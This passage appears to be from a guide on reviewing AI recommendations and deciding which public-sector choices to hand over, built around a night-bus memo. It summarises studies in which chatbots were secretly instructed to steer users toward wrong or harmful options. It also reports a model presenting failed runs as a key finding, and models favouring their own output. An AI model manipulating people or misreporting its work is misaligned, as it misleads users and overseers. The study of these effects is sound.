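A recommendation usually comes with arguments for only one side. To oppose it, the officer has to build the other case from nothing and then compare rough notes with two finished paragraphs. The notes will often look weaker only because nobody has spent as long on them.

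Fluent writing may add to this if readers take fluency as a sign of sound reasoning, but the evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it found had tested directly.

### Cognitive surrender and time pressure

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for accepting an AI's answer without evaluating it, in place of one's own reasoning. They distinguish this from using a tool while continuing to reason, as a driver does with satnav. In three experiments, people attempted seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

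In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Having the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong.

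These figures don't make consulting the chatbot a bad policy. If it is right with probability *a*, average accuracy beats working alone when

71.0*a* + 31.5(1 − *a*) > 45.8

which holds for any *a* above about 36%, assuming that people would use a better or worse chatbot in the same way. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be sensible. Their concern is that people may not know when they have done it.

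The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit cut accuracy on puzzles without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. People followed the chatbot's wrong answers 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. Time pressure seems to have impaired people's own reasoning but barely changed their willingness to follow the chatbot. An officer with ten minutes for the memo may trust the tool no more than usual, but will be less able to judge its recommendation for themselves.

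### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Unlike medical experiments, puzzles rarely test people in their own profession, so they are a poor model of professional work. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

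| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The researchers invented the suggestions, and users might soon stop trusting a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

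*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered, among other things, how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and the usual reference material. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

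Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who received unaltered recommendations, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The scores cover all six cases, so if the whole loss came from the three with errors, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. Training didn't fully protect the doctors from the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped.

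### Editing a drafted reply

Doctors who use AI to answer patients' messages receive a complete reply that they can send, edit or discard. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 messages with drafted replies. Four drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. Yet 75% considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error.

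At least 13 of 20 physicians left the error in a faulty draft. If 45% of the 20 sent it unedited, that is nine people, so at least four edited the draft and still missed the error. An organisation that counts edits as evidence of review would have counted these four as careful reviewers.

In real clinics, unlike in the simulation, doctors can ignore the drafts, and they usually do. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts they received. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of such drafts, reports that clinicians in real pilots nearly always edited the drafts they used and that time savings were inconsistent. The simulation is therefore a poor guide to how many errors reach patients, but it is better evidence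 that reading a finished draft is a weak way to find errors.

Review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review paper on AI-drafted clinical notes, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition. One likely reason is that reviewers can spot a garbled word on the page, but must open the patient's record to notice an outdated drug dose in a fluent reply. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to identify, and describes a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note.

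### Advisers with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advisers that were meant to persuade, unlike the errors in those drafts. The science journal PNAS published the study in September 2026. Its 233 participants considered ordinary decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or responding to criticism at work. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. Participants rated all four, talked to a GPT-4o adviser for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

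Some participants had a neutral adviser. Others had one whose instructions awarded it 100 points for steering them to a particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and none for the best one. A third group had an adviser with the same aim and a list of established manipulation tactics.

According to the published results in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), advisers with a hidden aim multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by about five to eight. The shift was up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. Adding manipulation tactics made no reliable difference. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% of people whose adviser had only the hidden aim and 78.9% of those whose adviser also had the tactics still called it helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser.

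The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, misreported the increase in odds as people choosing badly "five to eight times more often", which is a much larger effect. A rise from 25% to 62.5% multiplies the odds by five, from 1:3 to 5:3, but makes bad choices only 2.5 times as common.

The decisions were hypothetical, and the advisers had each participant's personality profile. People had rated every option before the adviser wrote anything, but having a first view on record didn't stop them from abandoning it, which is the most useful detail for anyone designing a review.

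Specialists did no better in an experiment by Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*. They had 225 physicians work through cases from their own field, neurocritical care. Each physician used the same model twice, once with hidden instructions to steer them towards correct options and once with hidden instructions to steer them towards harmful ones. Under the harmful instructions, harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49% and correct ones fell from 83% to 25%. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision under those instructions, 141 reported nothing unusual about the model. Two physicians in the study suspected systematic steering.

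Clinical experience did not clearly protect these physicians, though it had helped the radiologists. The radiologists could compare a bare suggestion with the image, while the physicians were talking to a system that could answer their objections. That may explain the difference, but the experiments differ in many other ways.

These results show how far a conversation can move people, but they don't measure the usual effect, because an ordinary office tool has no instruction to harm anyone.

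### Whether people and AI do better together

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to fall short of the better one when the task was making decisions, and did better when the task was creating content. It also tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A plausible reason is that someone who is better at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

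The pooled experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most predate the current kind of assistant. Later trials with language models found a related problem. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it, yet access to it hardly improved physicians' diagnoses.

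Some groups have gained more. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Rankings improved for 65 students and got worse for 26, and the students who started out weakest gained the most. Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than the others did, so they could apparently tell that it had influenced them, but not whether it had helped.

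Remedies that make people more sceptical will protect them from wrong advice, but may also lead them to reject correct advice. When the tool is usually right, the loss can be greater than the benefit.

### When neither answer is wrong

All of these experiments score people against a right answer, or at least one that researchers or an expert panel chose. Judgment calls have no such answer, so the important question is whether the tool changed the result by favouring one conclusion, as it usually did for the analysts in Anthropic's trial.

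Opinions can shift in the same way. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote essays on issues such as the death penalty, using a tool that suggested biased completions. Without realising it, they moved towards the position the completions favoured.

Other results are less worrying. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) studied how much people chose to donate after talking to a chatbot, after talking to another person, or without advice. Participants judged the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but average donations didn't differ. People probably know roughly how they feel about giving to charity, whereas many of Anthropic's analysts seem to have had no view about yield per hectare until the agent gave them one. The averages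 could also be similar because advice led some people to give more and others to give less.

Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested 1,500 people in 30 kinds of decision, some objective and some subjective. The AI was sycophantic, offering more considerations for whatever the person already favoured, but its advice still moved people away from their initial leanings on average. Most of the experts Schwardmann surveyed hadn't predicted this shift, which Schwardmann attributes to the information in the advice. The result is good evidence against the fear that chatbots only confirm what people already think. It is less reassuring about authorship, because people would also look less polarised if they gave up different first views for the same AI-supplied view.

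### Remedies and their costs

Researchers have tested several ways of reviewing a proposed conclusion, but mostly on tasks with a right answer.

| Remedy | Testing so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own view first | Experiments on X-rays and meal choices | People also reject good advice |
| Delaying the AI's answer | Tested together with other designs | Waiting, and users dislike it |
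| Evidence without a recommendation | Experiments on meal choices | The reader has to do the comparing |
| The best case for each option | Questions with a right answer, but only a proposal for judgment calls | Twice the reading, and a weak option may look strong |
| Explanations | Many experiments, with mixed results | Can increase trust in wrong advice |
| Warnings and training | Warnings failed in one large study, and the trial of trained doctors had no untrained group | Staff time and false confidence |
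| Ratings from other AI models | One trial with doctors | Mistakes that the models share get a good rating |
| Rewards and immediate feedback | One experiment with puzzles | Someone has to know the right answer |

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of whether it matters if people see the AI's answer before forming their own. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who had to record a provisional finding before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They took no longer overall. Committing to a view first therefore seems to anchor people to their own answer instead of the tool's. This is better for judgment calls, because reviewers at least know where their own answer came from, but it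 may be worse when the tool is much more accurate than they are.

A recorded view is useful even if it doesn't help the reviewer resist the tool, because it lets them see afterwards that they changed their mind and ask why. Sabour and colleagues could measure how far people had shifted only because they had the earlier ratings.

The main evidence on delay comes from *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. They compared ordinary advice with three designs meant to make people think first: asking for a decision before showing the advice, making people wait for it, or showing it only on request. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people gave the worst ratings to those that reduced it most. Because the result combines all three designs, it is little evidence of what waiting does alone. A delay gives people time to think, but some will spend it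 on something else.

Withholding the recommendation looks more promising. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), Gajos and Mamykina gave people either a recommendation with an explanation or only the explanation. Both improved decisions about food, but people learned only when they had to reach the conclusion themselves. An officer could ask the tool for the passenger counts, the rules for counting them and the facts about drivers, but not for a final paragraph. The tool would still choose which evidence to show, so the sources would still need checking.

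Having the tool argue both sides has had some success on questions with a right answer. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges got 88% right, compared with 60% without help. A judgment call may have no false answer for the debate to expose, but the reviewer at least doesn't have to write the opposing case alone. The order in which the reviewer reads the two cases may also influence the decision, so a coin flip should determine which comes first.

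Explaining a single recommendation in more detail is a weaker remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, finds that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. An explanation can expose a bad step in the reasoning, but it also gives the user another argument for accepting the recommendation.

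Warnings had no effect in the autocomplete experiments, whether people saw them before the essay or in a debriefing after it. Knowledge of AI may even make people overconfident. Requarth describes a study in which people used ChatGPT on law school admission questions, and those who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. Training may still help people use good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models after a course on them.

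Two remedies reduced the harm from wrong answers by giving people information about accuracy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained doctors worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, which gave deliberately wrong recommendations in three. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial didn't test the benchmark and the traffic light separately. The light would also be misleading on a judgment call, because it would show green when the three models merely shared a preference.

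In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been correct. When the chatbot was wrong, the participants who consulted it rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% without the payment and feedback. They followed its correct answers slightly more often, 92% of the time instead of 88%. None of the other remedies has such a clear result in both directions, but this one depends on quick feedback. A department could use closed cases to give staff this kind of practice in spotting errors, but not in making judgment calls.

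For judgment calls, the best available approach is probably to look at the evidence without a recommendation, record a view, and then read a case for each side. Each step has some support from tasks with right answers, but the combination is still a proposal.

### One review from start to finish

Suppose the officer uses this combination before the June memo goes to the director. The options are to extend the night buses for a year or to continue the trial for three months and collect more data.

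The officer first asks the tool for a table of the evidence with page numbers and no recommendation. It shows both passenger counts, the effect of the festival weekends, the required 300 passengers a night and the driver shortage. The officer reads the page about drivers and then writes a dated note:

*Three more months. The count could be as low as 280, and we don't know whether the operator has the drivers. About 65% sure. I'd change my mind if a longer contract solved the staffing problem.*

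Next, the officer opens two new conversations and asks in each for the strongest honest case for one of the options, in at most 200 words, with a page number for every fact. Neither prompt mentions the officer's view, since a sycophantic tool might favour it. The officer then flips a coin to order the two cases, and the case for a year comes first.

| The case for a year | The case for three months |
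|---|---|
| Three of the four ways of counting passengers give at least 300 | The strictest way gives 280, and there are no winter figures |
| Drivers may not apply for a job that lasts three months, so a short trial could prolong the shortage | The city shouldn't promise a year of buses while one night in five may be cancelled |
| Night workers can't plan around a service that may soon end | A mistake costs less if the contract is short |

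The officer knew most of this already, but hadn't thought about how the length of the contract affects hiring. That point bears directly on the main reason in the note. It has no page number, so it is the tool's conjecture and not something from the folder.

The officer rings the operator, which has nine of the twelve drivers it needs and says it could fill the other three posts only if it had a longer contract. Because the operator would profit from a longer contract, the officer asks for its recruitment records. They show that nobody applied for three-month posts in the spring, while the operator filled every year-long post within eight weeks.

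The case for a year is now stronger, but the count is still low and the winter figures are still missing. The officer chooses an option that neither case proposed, a year's contract that the city can end after three months. Until the operator has hired the rest of the drivers, the buses run only on the nights that nine drivers can cover. The officer then replaces the tool's recommendation and attaches a *decision record*, a short account of the options, who proposed and chose them, the reasons, and the checks.

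| Entry | What the officer writes |
|---|---|
| Options | A year; three months; a year with a way out after three months |
| Who proposed them | The tool's first draft proposed a year. I preferred three months, then worked out the third option |
| Who chose | I did |
| Reasons | A three-month contract would probably prolong the driver shortage. The passenger count is too uncertain to commit the city for a full year |
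| What changed my mind | The tool's argument about hiring, once the recruitment records supported it |
| Checks | Page 31, both passenger counts, a call to the operator, its recruitment records |
| Still unknown | Winter passenger numbers |

This takes about 70 minutes, compared with five to read and approve the original memo, and would be excessive for a less important choice. The tool influenced the result, because the officer might never have thought of the hiring problem without it. But if the records had shown that drivers do apply for three-month posts, the officer would have kept to the first view, however persuasive the tool's case for a year.

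## Deciding which choices to hand over

The officer spent 70 minutes reviewing one recommendation. At that rate, reviewing a list of thirty choices would take 35 hours, so the department has to decide which ones need a full review and which the tool can make by itself.

Which choices to hand over depends on risk as well as on what the agent can do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's abilities from what an organisation lets it do, much as an employee may be able to negotiate a contract but still need approval to sign it. The framework, from the oil company ExxonMobil, has five levels of permission. At the lowest, the agent does a single task when called. The next three let it give advice, then carry out work under supervision, then pursue a goal within fixed limits. At the highest, it runs operations under a policy people wrote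 beforehand. An agent's abilities set the highest level it could have, but the organisation may choose a lower one because of the risk.

This scale puts advice near the bottom because a person still decides what to do with it, but that understates the influence of advice on judgment calls. The analysts in Anthropic's trial could reject every suggestion, yet they usually chose the option the agent favoured. The levels also apply to a whole system, while a single memo contains choices that need very different treatment, so giving permission for one choice at a time is safer.

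### What to ask about each choice

**Is there a right answer, and can somebody check it?** Work is easiest to hand over when somebody can check it, and AI can sometimes do it on a scale that people couldn't manage. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a language model rerun the published data and code from 4,452 economics articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. Anyone can confirm a flag by comparing two numbers, but whether the difference weakens the article is a judgment call. A right answer may also arrive too late to help. For example, nobody can check a forecast of next winter's passenger numbers until spring.

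**Who is more accurate?** A fair comparison is between the AI and whoever would otherwise make the choice, on the same cases. An average over all cases can be misleading. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a mathematical model of people who hand over decisions without reviewing them. People can only sort cases by features they can see, so they have to hand over or keep cases that look alike to them as a group.

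Suppose the department needs to sort its 200 consultation responses, 40 of them handwritten, into support and opposition. The table shows how many each would sort correctly.

| | 160 typed | 40 handwritten | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | 144 | 36 | 180 |
| Tool A | 152 | 28 | 180 |
| Tool B | 156 | 16 | 172 |

Tool B is the least accurate overall. But if the officer keeps the handwritten responses and hands over the typed ones, the total is 192 with tool B and 188 with tool A. The most accurate tool is therefore not always the best one to delegate to. If the officer couldn't tell which responses were handwritten, they would have to hand over all the responses or none, and tool A would be better.

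**How much harm would a mistake do, and can somebody undo it?** *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) suggests that organisations can delegate routine, reversible actions widely but may need stronger authorisation for costly or irreversible ones. Reversibility often depends on how soon somebody notices the mistake. While the memo is a draft, a wrong passenger count takes an hour to fix. Once the city has announced a year of night buses, people may leave their jobs to take night shifts, and a correction won't get those jobs back.

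**Does the choice depend on values?** If it does, comparing accuracy doesn't help, because there is no correct answer. The tool can still help if the person with the right to choose sets a rule. The director might decide that the city won't promise any route on which the operator expects to cancel more than 5% of buses. The tool can then check each route against that limit. The rule needs an exception for cases the director didn't have in mind, such as the only night bus to a hospital.

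**Would many users of the same model make the same mistake?** Imagine twenty cities that each have a 5% chance of wrongly extending a night-bus trial. If their mistakes are independent, there is almost no chance that even half of them get it wrong. If all twenty rely on one model that makes the same mistake everywhere, there is a 5% chance that they all do. On average, one city gets it wrong in either case, but when all twenty do, they compete for the same drivers and none can learn from a neighbour that chose differently. People with the same training can also make the same mistakes, so the question is whether sharing a model makes this worse. The agent in Anthropic's trial usually made the same choices when nobody steered it, which suggests that it could.

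### When AI chooses better than experts

Researchers should, it seems, keep the choice of which experiment to run next, since good researchers could disagree about it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well people and models make this choice on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting data to train a language model. They described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one for everybody, ran it and reported the results, so the comparison didn't depend on who wrote better code.

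Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one processor. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, who weren't allowed to use AI to design or interpret experiments. They then compared the models with the best expert attempt on each problem. If that expert took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' cost $9,123, including their pay. On this measure, the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

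This is a strong argument for handing over some judgment calls. The final score measures how well a whole series of experiment choices worked, even though nobody can say whether each one was right. An organisation can therefore compare people and tools on a judgment call if it can score the outcomes over many attempts.

But the result depends on having a good scoring method. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance, and the experts never tried this harder version. Still, it makes sense that a model would do worse when it has to work out what counts as success.

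Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, but none of the experts' submissions did either. Models and experts both mostly combined or tuned known methods.

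TasteVal gave everyone the problem to solve, so it didn't test who is better at choosing problems. Anthropic came closer by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the benchmark's answers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for random guessing. Experts' initial preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, so many pairs of proposals may have no right answer to use in comparing people with models.

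### When AI falls short of a staff standard

In October 2026, Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, tried to hand over its own work by giving six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards they apply to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

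One mistake shows why 65% can be much less useful than it sounds. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to write their answers, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who trusted that finding would have been misled about what the models could do, however good the rest of the report was.

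Epoch tested six newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason not to ask a tool whether its work still needs a person.

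These results don't contradict TasteVal. A model that is given the scoring criteria can keep trying until its score improves. Much of Epoch's work provides no score after each attempt, and part of the task is recognising what matters. Epoch also judges the work by its own standard, which includes its house style, so another organisation might accept work that Epoch would send back.

Other tests show a similar weakness in open-ended work. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models hadn't seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of that method's improvement. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an index of how often human judges rate AI work on freelance projects as at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the newsletter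 Import AI (2026), that rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. That is still low, but a department that made its decision in October 2025 would have had good reason to test again by July.

Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making in its daily work, and it removed that task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch still has trouble handing over charts that require a designer to decide what to leave out.

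### Whether a review is worth the time

An organisation can partly hand over a choice by having the tool propose an answer and a person review it. Whether this reduces errors depends on how many mistakes the reviewer catches and how many correct answers they wrongly change.

Suppose a tool handles 1,000 cases that have right answers and gets 40 wrong. A reviewer wrongly overturns 1% of the 960 correct answers, which adds 9.6 errors on average. The number of errors after review is then:

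errors = 40 × (1 − share of errors caught) + 960 × 0.01

| | No review | Reviewer catches 30% | Reviewer catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's errors that remain | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| Errors the reviewer adds | 0 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Total | 40 | about 38 | about 22 |
| Review time at 3 minutes a case | 0 | 50 hours | 50 hours |
| Time spent per error avoided | – | 21 hours | 2.7 hours |

The weaker reviewer spends more than a working week to avoid two or three errors. A 30% catch rate is plausible, because in the simulation with drafted replies to patients, only 25% to 35% of physicians dealt adequately with each error.

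Reviewing these cases reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer catches more than 24% of the tool's 40 errors, because the reviewer also adds about 9.6 new ones. The requirement gets stricter as the tool improves. If the tool made only 10 errors, the reviewer would add 9.9 and would have to catch 99% of the tool's errors to break even. A reviewer who caught 70% would raise the total from 10 to about 13. Review that once reduced errors can therefore start to increase them as the tool improves, even if the reviewer is as careful as before.

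But some errors do more harm than others. Suppose a wrongly overturned answer takes an hour to correct, and the department also measures the harm from the tool's errors in hours. The weaker reviewer spends 50 hours on review, creates 9.6 hours of repairs, and catches 12 errors. This review is worthwhile if each of those errors would have done more than about 5 hours of harm. For the stronger reviewer, who catches 28, the threshold is about 2 hours. If an uncaught error would do 20 hours of harm, even the weaker reviewer saves the department about 180 hours overall.

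A full review is probably a waste of time if it would only prevent a misfiled comment on a bus consultation. When a mistake could injure somebody, a full review can be worthwhile even if the reviewer adds more errors than they remove, as long as the added errors are minor. Staff hours are a poor measure of an injury, so the department should decide separately which harms it won't accept to save staff time.

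Reviewing fewer cases can work better than reviewing all of them. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 cases contain 30 of the 40 errors. If a reviewer checks only those 200, catches 70% of their errors and wrongly overturns 1% of their correct answers, about 21 errors remain in total. That is slightly fewer than after reviewing everything, and it takes 10 hours instead of 50. The department must be able to recognise those 200 cases beforehand, as with the handwritten responses.

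The calculation assumes that the reviewer can change the result in practice. A reviewer who approves everything adds no new errors but leaves all 40 in place. Some laws require a human decision regardless of the calculation. When a choice depends on values, there are no errors to count, so the reviewer's job is to make the choice.

### What people want to keep

What people want from their own work matters alongside accuracy and cost. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* reports interviews with 17 scientists by the research institute Ai2. Many were happy to hand over time-consuming work such as processing large datasets, writing code and administration, which would leave them more time for fieldwork, mentoring and new ideas. They also wanted to be able to check how an agent had worked, including which sources it left out and which files it opened.

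Some of the researchers interviewed had reasons for keeping work that were unrelated to how well the AI would do it. An early-career biologist deliberately limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach. Another researcher asked whether a correct result was enough if the researcher learned nothing from producing it. Organisations have a practical reason to care about this learning too, because someone who has never sorted consultation responses by hand will find it harder to notice when an AI tool sorts them badly. The interviews can't show how common these views are, because 17 people from an existing network of researchers are not a representative sample.

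*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz et al., 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each considered nine tasks from a set of 45, one from each of nine areas of life. People were more willing to delegate communication and travel, and less willing to delegate mental health, physical health and professional work. Those who trusted the agent more or expected to save money wanted more automation, while those who feared that automation would make the activity less fulfilling wanted less. Concern about privacy made no difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

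In their written answers, people often said they wanted the AI to do much of the work while a person stayed involved or had the final say. Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy. They cite an earlier study of 844 work tasks, in which workers wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary on nearly half.

These answers are about imagined situations, and people may choose differently when they are busy. Having only the final say may also not be enough, because earlier choices can largely settle the outcome, as they seem to have done in Anthropic's trial. People who want to keep a decision may have to keep some of the less interesting choices that lead to it. The director, for example, would at least need to know that there are two passenger counts.

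### Handing over in stages

An organisation can hand over a choice in stages. Suppose a clinic pilots an AI that can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

The pilot starts with a choice that fits the criteria fairly well. The list limits how badly the AI can choose, and a patient can usually stop using a cream that irritates the skin. This makes the second stage easier to justify, because a physician who finds a bad prescription afterwards can often still intervene. A later review would be too late for a drug that could cause serious harm with the first dose.

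The numbers 100 and 500 also determine how much a clean record can prove. If the AI makes a mistake with probability *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no mistakes in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 100 patients without a mistake, the physician can rule out an error rate above about 3% with 95% confidence, but not one of 2%. After 500, the limit falls to 0.6%. (Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answers.) A single mistake in the first 100 would raise the limit to about 4.7%, so the organisation should decide beforehand whether one mistake means starting again.

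These limits assume that the physician notices every mistake. If they catch only 30%, then 100 cases with no recorded mistakes are compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%, and 500 such cases with a rate of 2%. Having a second physician examine some patients without seeing the AI's choice would give a better idea of what the first misses.

Rare mistakes are even harder to rule out. An AI that makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 cases has a 61% chance of getting through 500 cases without one. Ruling out a rate that high takes about 3,000 cases without a dangerous mistake. For a cream that might irritate the skin, 500 cases may be enough, but relying on so few would be reckless for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000.

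A clean record also applies only to the kind of patients and the model version it came from. If the first 500 patients have mild acne, their results are weak evidence about severe cases. If the model changes substantially, the organisation has good reason to go back a stage, which is easier if it has kept physicians available.

The transport department can use the same method for its consultation responses, but the tool doesn't need a perfect record. It only has to make fewer mistakes than the officer, who gets about 10% of the responses wrong. Two colleagues agree on the correct labels for 100 typed responses from an earlier consultation, and the tool then sorts the same responses. If it makes four mistakes or fewer, the department can rule out an error rate above about 9% and let the tool sort typed responses. The department can't test the tool this way on how many cancelled buses are acceptable,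 because no number of past cases would show that the tool had chosen correctly.

### A filled-in allocation for the night-bus memo

The table applies the criteria to the memo. It has separate columns for who does the work and who decides, because the tool can do most of the work on a choice that the director should make. Zheng, Pan and Lan recommend the same distinction for scientific projects. The department should fill in the table before the next memo and test the tool again when the model changes.

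| Choice | Main reason | Who does the work | Who decides | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which files to read | A missed file could change the result, but a full reading is easy to require | Tool | Officer, by a standing rule to read everything | Software compares the tool's log with the folder |
| Passenger totals | One right answer | Tool | Tool | A script repeats the sums |
| Sorting typed responses | The tool is more accurate, and single mistakes matter little | Tool | Tool, once it passes the test of 100 | Officer reads a random 20 |
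| Sorting handwritten responses | The officer is more accurate | Officer | Officer | A colleague reads the unclear ones |
| Which passenger count to rely on | Competent officers could differ, and other cities may use the same model | Tool calculates the result with each count | Officer | The memo gives both counts |
| Which risks to raise | A missing risk could leave people stranded | Officer ranks the risks, then the tool suggests others | Officer | Officer compares the ranking with the draft |
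| How many cancelled buses are acceptable | Values | Tool estimates the cancellations | Director | Director writes down the limit and the reason |
| Extend the trial or collect more data | Values, and a public promise is hard to undo | Tool argues for each option, and the officer writes the recommendation | Director | Full review with a decision record |
| Wording | Easy to change before the memo goes out | Tool | Tool, within the officer's conclusions | Officer looks for changes of meaning |
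| Sending the memo | Nobody can unsend it | Officer | Officer | The tool has no access to email |

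## Noticing when the division of work has shifted

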